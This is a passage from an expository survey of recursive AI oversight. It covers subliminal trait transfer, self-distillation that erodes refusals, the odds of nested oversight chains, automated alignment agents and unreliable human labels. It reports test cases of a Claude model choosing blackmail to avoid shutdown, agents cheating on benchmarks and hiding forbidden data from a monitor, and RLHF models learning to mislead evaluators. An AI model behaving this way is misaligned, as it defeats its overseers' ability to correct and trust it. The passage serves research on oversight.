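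GPT-4 compared the models' answers. The second model won 55.5% of comparisons with the first and lost 11.7%. The third won 47.7% against the second and lost 12.5%. The rest were ties. After the first model, training did not directly use any human labels.

Other models brought in human judgment indirectly. Llama 2-Chat, which had learned from over a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop training. The trained model also became better at judging answers, but the researchers measured this against stored human rankings of existing answers. A model could get better at ranking those while still overrating its own answers when they had a new fault.

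The gains didn't extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggests that the models were mainly making better use of what they already knew. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes the same weakness and has the model judge individual steps of a solution. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually.

A simpler version shows how self-reward can strengthen both good and bad tendencies. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If training fits this reward exactly, each round squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers. Suppose a question has only two possible answers:

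| Probability of the right answer at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 31% | 16% |

The model becomes more confident whether or not it already favoured the right answer, but it becomes more accurate only if it did. Yuan and colleagues' model scored answers against written criteria, so it could sometimes have rejected the answer it favoured. But it wrote and judged answers using the same knowledge, and it received no new human labels that could have corrected that knowledge where it was wrong.

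### How far training on principles carries over

Principles are useful in an oversight chain only if a model applies them to cases that its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail in up to 96% of runs. According to the paper, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

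In one successful training set, the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model learned to give advice that fitted Claude's constitution. In experiments on older models, this training reduced the models' own misbehaviour in the test to about zero. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A good score on cases like the training examples may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other cases, and fresh human judgments are more informative on situations the training left out.

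### Traits hidden in ordinary data

People can't always catch a model's faults by reading the data it writes for its successor. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model with some trait generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a second model picks up the trait by training on that data.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal, although the numbers contain no reference to cats. In the original experiments, this happened when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed, as with GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

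One explanation is that models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways. Imitating the teacher's numbers then moves the student's weights in roughly the direction that gave the teacher its trait. A model with different weights would have to move in another direction to produce the same numbers.

The condition is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, mostly in models with 160 million parameters. They measured the increase in a student's likelihood of naming the teacher's favourite animal, and counted the runs in which this increase was larger than for every student in a control group. The last column gives the median increase in those runs.

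| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, though one run with different starting weights and data order reached 61 points. The gap between same-model and different-model transfer was also smaller within the OLMo family, with a median of 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different starting weights and data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Using a judge or data generator from another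 model family therefore probably reduces the risk of transfer, but doesn't rule it out.

More consequential traits can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with teachers and students from the same base model. One teacher, which always tried to cheat in a chess game, wrote number sequences, and students trained on them tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9%, and students of teachers without the cheating tendency in at most 7.3%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on that teacher's number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when the name was female and never when it was male.

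Transfer was often stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words, as is common in distillation. Those probabilities carry much more information than the words the teacher chose, and people reading the text don't see them.

These experiments used teachers deliberately given strong traits, and narrow data that a developer would rarely use alone. But oversight chains often meet the condition for strong transfer, a shared base model, because a developer may build several generations from the same one. People who checked the chess teacher's number sequences, whether 5% or all of them, would see only numbers, so they would have to watch the student play chess to find out what it had picked up.

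### Safe answers that make a model unsafe

In subliminal learning, the teacher already has the unwanted trait. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that a model can also become unsafe by training on its own safe answers.

In self-distillation, a developer gives a model a request with some extra text, or cue, then trains the model to respond the same way without the cue. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next update. Developers can use self-distillation to make the effect of useful feedback permanent.

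Abdel Sadek and colleagues attached the same short cue to each of 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. They then measured how often the trained models complied with a benchmark of 440 other harmful requests. The main tests used Qwen3 and Phi-4 models with 14 billion parameters.

Training each model on answers it wrote with the cue "Excellent" raised compliance from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4. The same method with an irrelevant cue, "I like Owls", raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. Training on answers written without the cue, with "Excellent" used only to set the target probabilities, raised compliance to between 47% and 57%.

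As a control, the researchers used the cue "Do not help with my request". Compliance fell or stayed about the same, so repeated self-distillation doesn't always make a model less safe. The cue's effect on the model matters, and that effect can be hard to guess from the cue's meaning. Before training, "Excellent" didn't make the models more compliant.

The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with feedback from a simulated user, who praised the first refusals and didn't pressure the model to comply. Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. Compliance sometimes rose even when the training requests were harmless, though not when those harmless requests were selected at random.

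Compliance fell slightly in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), but the change increased steadily with model size, reaching a 64-point rise in the largest (32 billion). Larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, which may give each update a larger effect to build on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words and that later updates amplify the change, but they haven't fully tested this explanation. Such amplification would be a gain above 1 in the loop equation.

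The results show that this can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary training. The researchers tested two families of models and reported the stage of training at which a separate set of questions showed the most harm. Each round was also one small update, whereas a great many updates of different kinds separate one released model from the next.

Checking the training data would have misled developers. People who read the first answers would have approved all of them, and scores in mathematics and instruction following stayed about the same. The change showed up in responses to harmful requests outside the training set. Even a small test would have caught the largest effect, a rise in compliance from 31% to 97%, which is about 33 more compliant answers in a sample of 50. A developer would have to repeat the test during training, because the first updates looked safe.

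### The odds that every overseer succeeds

If a model can depart from intent without obvious signs in its training data, another model could check it before it becomes the next overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues call a series of such checks nested scalable oversight. A trusted weaker model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one.

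They treat each check as a game, and rate both sides with the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer has a rating of G and the overseen model a rating of H, the overseer wins with a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time, and one 400 points ahead wins 91%. Each model has separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, because some games favour one side. If a single failure ruins the chain, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link:

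P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a chain has ten independent links and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each link would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

A developer can shorten the gap at each link by adding more links, but every link is another chance to fail. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal ability. If each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings, the formula gives these results:

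| Number of links | Success at each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

A chain of four links does best in this example, but it still fails two times out of three. A chain of 20 links has small gaps but does no better than a single link. If the game gives the overseen model the advantage instead, a single link is usually best, because each extra link adds another contest that the overseer will probably lose.

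Engels and colleagues estimated ratings for real language models in four games. One was debate, in which a judge model had to pick the right side. In the others, models tried to identify a hidden opponent in a group, find a concealed fault in a program, or contain an AI in a simulated crisis. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The estimates are for a final model 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of links:

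| Game | Estimated success of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Concealed fault in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated containment | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points above chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. Random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so debate's much higher estimate is weak evidence of which form of oversight is more useful.

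The researchers tested only single links and calculated the success of longer chains from the fitted ratings. They also instructed the overseen models to work against the overseers. Models that weren't trying to do this might be easier to oversee, and models that hid their aims better could be harder.

The product formula also assumes that each link's chance of success doesn't depend on the others. If ten links each have a 95% chance but always fail together for the same reason, such as a fault that none of the models can recognise, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time. If no two links ever fail together, it succeeds 50% of the time. The 60% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

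A gradual decline would be worse. An overseer with a small fault might pass its check and then judge its successor slightly less reliably. If the chance of success fell by one percentage point per link, from 95% at the first to 86% at the tenth, the whole chain would succeed 37% of the time. The formula counts each link as a success or a failure, so it can't represent a model that is mostly on intent but slightly worse than its predecessor.

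The formula also leaves out any human judgment after people choose the first trusted overseer. If people made fresh judgments at every link and repaired 80% of the failures, each link would succeed 99% of the time instead of 95%, and ten independent links would all succeed 90% of the time. But people would have to recognise most failures in models increasingly more capable than they are. If they repaired 80% of the failures at the first five links and none at the last five, all ten would succeed only 74% of the time.

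### Models that repair alignment failures

An overseer that finds a fault still has to correct it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known failures, including deception, flattery and making claims that a source doesn't support. It followed Wen and colleagues' study of automated weak-to-strong research.

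For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. After each attempt, they saw scores on three to five benchmarks, while another benchmark stayed hidden. The rules prohibited them from training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

The leading method improved the model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods chosen by their score on only one benchmark didn't produce results that carried over, so the variety of the tests seems to have mattered.

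Chen and colleagues decided what counted as a failure by choosing the ten failures and selecting public benchmarks that other researchers had created. Before accepting a benchmark, they examined about 25 of its examples and 25 model answers by hand. Most failures had at least four benchmarks, so they examined roughly 2,000 items in total. The agents' training data contained few or no new human labels, but the scores that guided the agents depended on a large amount of earlier human work.

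Models ran some of the other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios for open-ended audits, held the conversations and judged the results. These audits also showed improvement for nearly all the failures. The fresh scenarios made them a useful check, but a blind spot in the judge could have affected every audit.

The agents did better than 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' best method scored 20% higher than the best human proposal. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts to fix each failure. In a separate test, starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. This suggests that people contributed more by choosing the failures and tests than by suggesting methods.

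The repairs lowered scores for following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because its samples were too small to rule out chance. The check could reliably reject only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. If each link in a chain included such a repair, losses too small to fail the check could add up.

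Chen and colleagues also tested a real case of a weaker model helping to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples from templates and public datasets and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

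This is the most direct evidence here about training a frontier successor, and it is encouraging. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than its student by the researchers' measure. The same kind of automated audit also both guided the search and produced the final score, so the improvement may partly reflect a good fit to that audit. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a successor would normally undergo.

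In the main study, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran the same method to get a luckier score, and some disguised forbidden training data. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. But the agents and the monitor used the same model, so the monitor might accept an agent's justification for cheating. The agents also often described their cheating in their reasoning, which future models might not do.

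Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure, and that agents can't work on these. More attempts at the ten known failures wouldn't reveal them. Someone would first have to notice the behaviour in the current model, decide it was wrong and turn it into a test.

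## When the human judgments are themselves unreliable

A person can look at the current model's work and still learn little about it. The case may be too hard, the model may have chosen all the evidence, or the person may copy the model's answer. The developer then records a fresh human judgment and h rises, although nearly all the information in the label came from the model.

### What a copied judgment is worth

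Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-choice questions and a person working alone is right on 73%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62% of the questions, and the answer they agree on is right 89% of the time. The developer can look for errors in the questions where they disagree. If the person copies the model, they agree on every question and are right 75% of the time, and the developer has no disagreements to investigate.

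A copied answer adds no new evidence, so Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, count distinct observations instead of reports. For example, if a program is as likely to be safe as not, and three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time all call it safe, the probability that it is safe rises to about 98%. If two of the sources only repeated the first, the probability rises only to 80%. Language models can mistake repeated reports for new evidence. In tests on artificial evidence reports, eight reports that only repeated old evidence shifted a model's belief by about as much as a move from 50% to 73%. Training models to track where each report came from reduced the shift by about 90%.

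### Checking an answer after seeing it

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can correct a model they know is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. For each one, they guessed, discussed the question with an OpenAI model, and answered again. The model alone was right on three of the four.

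People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The conversation typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they also moved towards the wrong ones.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them were right 74% of the time. Together they did roughly 1,700 hours of research, and would have been at least as accurate if they had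 accepted every answer.

After doing the research, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the model's claims made people trust its conclusion. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but their judgments were probably more useful to a developer because they couldn't have copied the model's mistakes.

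These results seem to conflict with an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. That strategy helps less as models become able to answer every question the person can.

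### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The models in those studies hadn't trained on the reviewers' verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards whatever people are likely to approve. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known answers. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

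| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were hardly more accurate than before training. On the reading task with the first reward, the share of evaluators' verdicts that were wrong rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. Evaluators were still careful, using all three minutes on reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators thought to run.

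A later replication, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on the cause. It found that the training code for the reading task cut each story to a small fraction of its length. In more than 85% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

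Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on other details. They found that the code had also cut about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the other two models or repeat the tests with people.

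Wen and colleagues replied that real evaluators also lack the time to check long sources. This fairly describes some oversight, but the reply narrows what the experiment supports. The evaluators did approve more wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. In an oversight chain, the human judge may lack those facts even when the model has them, and nobody in this dispute tested that case with people.

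Other results point the same way, though their evidence about human judges is less direct. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, but also increased empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths and unverified claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

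### Annotators who use language models

People can also let a model do the judging without telling the developer. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models for a summarising task. The researchers didn't know whether this would hold for tasks less suited to such models, and the estimate is now old. If 40% of supposedly human labels came from a model, a recorded human share of 10% would really be 6%. At a per-link error of 1 point, that would raise the limit in the simple loop from 10 points to about 17.

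Developers sometimes show annotators a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to mark themes such as vaccine hesitancy in quotations from community meetings. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

The suggestions didn't save time. In the main test, people took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. People who saw suggestions generally felt more confident and adopted many of the suggested labels. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people without suggestions, so inattention probably doesn't explain the effect.

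When Schroeder and colleagues used the labels people had made with a model's suggestions as the correct answers, the language models scored significantly higher. A developer who tested the suggesting model against these labels would be comparing it partly with its own suggestions. The labels would also make the next model look closer to human judgment than it was if it shared the suggesting model's tendencies.

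### Tired reviewers and their approvals

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how poor reviewing could get worse with each round of training. An agent asks for approval so often that people stop reading carefully. The developer treats their approvals as signs of success and trains on them. The next agent learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, and people check those even less.

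Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are faulty. An alert reviewer and a tired one both approve all the sound actions, but the alert reviewer also approves 20 of the faulty ones and the tired reviewer approves 60. With the tired reviewer, the training data contain three times as many faulty actions marked as good, yet the approval rate rises from 92% to 96%, which looks like progress.

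The first step has the most support. Mitchell and colleagues cite decades of research on automation, and more recent work on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite evidence that people prefer and trust flattering models. For the next step, they point out that developers commonly train on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond.

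The complete loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They don't present an experiment that trains an agent on tired people's approvals and then measures whether the new agent makes people less careful. They propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire, which would be a useful first test.

If the loop exists, the human bias b in the equation for the simple loop isn't constant. If each link made reviewers one point more lenient, the error would eventually grow by one point per link, even if people supplied every label.

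### Can checking keep up with output?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of doing a task with AI falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human expertise. They give the cost of checking as

c = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. If an expert with twice the experience also earns twice as much, the check costs the same. When checking costs more than a firm is willing to pay, the firm may use the work unchecked and leave others to bear part of the risk.

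Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of experts to shrink. People learn to recognise faults partly by doing routine work, and firms are automating that work. Experts' corrections also become training data that help to automate more of it. The paper is a theoretical model, and its conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- **Checking depends on human time.** Unit tests and proof-checking software reduce the human work, and AI critiques have helped people find more faults. The model counts a check as machine work once software can measure the result, so what remains for people is hard to automate by definition. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could lower the cost of that part too.
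- **Unchecked work is unsafe.** Suppose output doubles every year while people's capacity to check it grows by 10%. If they check 10% of the output now, they will check only 0.5% in five years, although the number of checks will have risen by 61%. That is enough to measure an average error rate better than before. It isn't enough to stop a rare disaster in the other 99.5%.
- **AI checkers share the errors of the AI they check.** The model includes a large penalty for this, but Catalini and colleagues assume its size and don't estimate it. A checker from a different model family might share fewer errors.
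- **Expertise will decline.** They cite falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the argument, but it doesn't measure people's ability to check work, and simulated practice might replace some of the lost experience.

The argument is strongest for work whose faults take years to appear and can do great harm, and much weaker for work that software can test in seconds.

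### Mistakes, disagreements and changed minds

Two human labels can conflict without either being a mistake. A reviewer makes a mistake if they approve a summary without noticing an invented statistic and would reject it after seeing the source. But if two fully informed reviewers still disagree about whether the summary is too blunt, they have different standards. If both preferred cautious summaries last year and prefer frank ones now, their standards have changed.

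Mistakes, differences of taste and changes of standards need different responses. More evidence can correct a mistake. More reviewers can show how people divide over a question of taste, but can't settle it. When standards change, the developer has to replace or reinterpret labels that were accurate when people made them. For example, the crowdworkers whose harmlessness labels made earlier models evasive had followed their instructions.

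A model's suggestions can hide disagreement among annotators. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators often disagreed even without suggestions, and the researchers decided each label by a majority vote of five. If 60% of people would apply a label, a majority of five random people applies it 68% of the time. If a suggestion raises that share to 80%, the majority applies it 94% of the time, so the label looks almost settled even though people would disagree about it without the suggestion.

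It is also hard to tell whether someone who changes their mind has learned something or been misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser assigned to argue for one answer. Arguing for the truth gave the adviser little advantage, except with people who were already very confident. A change of mind is therefore better evidence of intent if the person still holds the new view after seeing information that the model didn't choose.

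### Remedies and their measured effects

Jones and colleagues also found the largest measured benefit of any remedy here, which came from telling people the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time when they never learned the correct answers, and 21% of the time when they did. For an assistant that was always right, the figures were 38% and 67%.

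| Remedy | Measured effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback on the correct answer | Always-wrong assistant persuaded people 21% of the time, not 48% | Someone must know the answer |
| Judging without seeing the AI's answer | 73% accuracy, against 74% after seeing it | Only ten people worked this way |
| Reading AI arguments for both answers | 73% accuracy, against 69% without them | Overall difference may be chance |
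| AI-written research questions | 73% accuracy, against 74% without them | Experts found only about 40% of the questions useful |
| $15 bonus for each correct answer | People still grew more confident in wrong answers | Other instructions changed too |

Arguments for both answers helped most when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. The arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, which is harmful if the model is usually right.

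Recording a person's judgment before showing them the model's answer takes little effort, but it doesn't stop the answer from influencing what they decide later. In both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, participants stated a first opinion and still moved towards wrong answers afterwards. A developer should therefore keep the first judgment as a separate label. For hard cases, the person needs time to research the question before seeing the answer, because an uninformed first guess is independent but not very accurate.

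Panels of experts have the same limit as voting among copies of a model. If the members judge separately, a majority vote corrects many of their independent mistakes but none of the mistakes they share. A developer would therefore gain more from adding someone with different knowledge or evidence than another similar expert.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and regular practice without AI, but they give no measured effects. Extra time alone may not be enough, since few people researched for longer than 20 minutes when the later part of Recchia and colleagues' second study allowed it. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators used all the time they had for reading questions, so a longer limit might have helped them.

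Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer misses 15 of 50 planted errors, the developer has direct evidence that the person's approvals are unreliable, and can arrange a break or more training before using that person's judgments. The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and it can become workplace surveillance if managers use the scores to judge staff.

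## Choosing which cases humans should judge

A developer can waste scarce human judgments on cases that a model already gets right. Suppose the model has labelled 100,000 comparisons, 5,000 of them wrongly, and people can check only 2,000. If they check a random sample, they will find about 100 mistakes. If the developer can identify a group in which 40% of the labels are wrong, people can check 2,000 labels from that group and correct about 800.

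In the simple loop, the random checks remove 2% of the inherited error at each link, and the targeted ones remove 16%. If each link adds 1 point of error, the total settles at 50 points with random checks and at about 6 with targeted ones. This advantage lasts only if the developer can find such a group at every link, and it covers only the kinds of mistake that end up in the group.

### Four ways to choose

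| Way of choosing | Cases that people judge | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Any case, with equal probability | Rare ones |
| By uncertainty | Cases where the model is least sure | Confident ones |
| By disagreement | Cases where several models give different verdicts | Ones that the models share |
| By cost | Cases where a wrong verdict could do the most harm | Small ones that add up, and harm that nobody foresaw |

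One way to choose cases for human judgment is to pick pairs of answers that a reward model scores nearly equally, because those are the pairs it is least sure about. *CoAct* (2026) describes this rule and another that picks the instructions on which a language model's own output is least predictable. A third strategy is to pick cases on which models disagree, which requires running several models. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) lists it among the classic strategies.

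A developer can choose cases by expected harm, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of misjudging which of two poems people prefer, and a 1% chance of approving a program that leaks passwords. If the leak would do 100 times as much harm as misjudging the poems, its expected harm is over three times as high, even though it is much less likely. The 1% estimate may be wrong, so it is safer to have people judge every case where the possible harm exceeds a set level.

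The developer can also choose who judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes methods that send each question to the annotators whose expertise should help most.

### Random selection is a strong competitor

Choosing cases by uncertainty is often no better than choosing them at random. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters on preferences between their own latest answers. One method chose the prompts on which the model was least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the model's implied preference. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

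The method did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B. With two of the judges, training on random pairs lowered its average score on standard benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points because some runs collapsed. Training on selected pairs barely lowered it. AI judges supplied all these labels, but *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that active selection also did no better than random selection for any method on crowd-sourced human preferences.

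Selection may matter more when people correct labels a model has already made. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the same judge labelled every training pair, so it had no weaker labels to correct.

### RLTHF: correcting the likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, started from such a stock. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the method works in rounds:

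1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a description of the task and labels every pair of answers.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels. For each pair, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score, then ranks the pairs by this gap.
3. The ranked gaps form a curve with two sharp bends. Before the first, the "elbow", the gaps are large and the labels are usually right. After the second, the "knee", the gaps are small or negative and many labels are wrong.
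4. Where the reward model contradicts a label as strongly as it supports the labels at the elbow, the developer reverses the label without asking anyone. People start judging pairs from that point on the curve.
5. The next training set contains the human-labelled pairs, each repeated several times, and machine-labelled pairs from well before the knee. A new reward model then produces a new ranking.

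A reward model can contradict its training labels because it learns the patterns that most of them follow. If GPT-4o picks the accurate summary in 95 of 100 similar pairs, the reward model learns to score accurate summaries higher and gives the other five labels a negative gap.

Xu and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset of 161,000 pairs of chat answers, and TL;DR, a dataset of 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. On new pairs from HH-RLHF, GPT-4o was 74.7% accurate, and the reward model was 89.6% accurate with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, the figures were 78.8% and 88.0%, with human labels for 7% of the dataset. They then trained language models on labels from each source and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the trained models with the original model.

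| Source of the labels | Wins on HH-RLHF | Wins on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

This is the basis for the claim that 6% to 7% of the annotation effort can match full human labelling. Those percentages are shares of each full dataset, but the researchers ran the rounds on a random quarter of each. In each round people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole, so reaching 6% and 7% took about six and seven rounds. By then people had labelled roughly a quarter of the pairs in use. Because each of those labelled pairs was repeated four times, human labels made up more than half of the training examples.

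The experiment also collected no new human judgments. The researchers used stored labels as the "human" ones and revealed them when the method selected those cases for human labeling. They had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the ones that disagreed with its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as ground truth.

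Their reason was that the original labels contain many annotator mistakes, which tend to be in the hard pairs that the method selects. Real annotators would make mistakes there too. The corrected labels also carried information from the full set of human judgments, so a developer who began with only 6% of ordinary labels might not get the same result as the experiment did with 6% of these unusually clean ones.

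Xu and colleagues report that targeted labels raised accuracy 15.9 times as much per label as random ones on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. In describing the random condition, they mention neither the repetition of human labels nor the removal of doubtful machine labels. These two steps made a large difference in a separate HH-RLHF test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini. Five rounds of targeted labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with the steps, but only to 75.8% without them. Accuracy reached 75.7% with no human labels at all, so targeting helped very little until the human labels also had enough weight.

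### Skywork-Reward-V2: learning from failures on human labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* worked on a much larger scale, with 40 million preference pairs from public collections. In the first stage, people labelled gold pairs and language models labelled silver ones. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, down to one at 90%.

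Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The team repeated this eight times and collected up to a million pairs.

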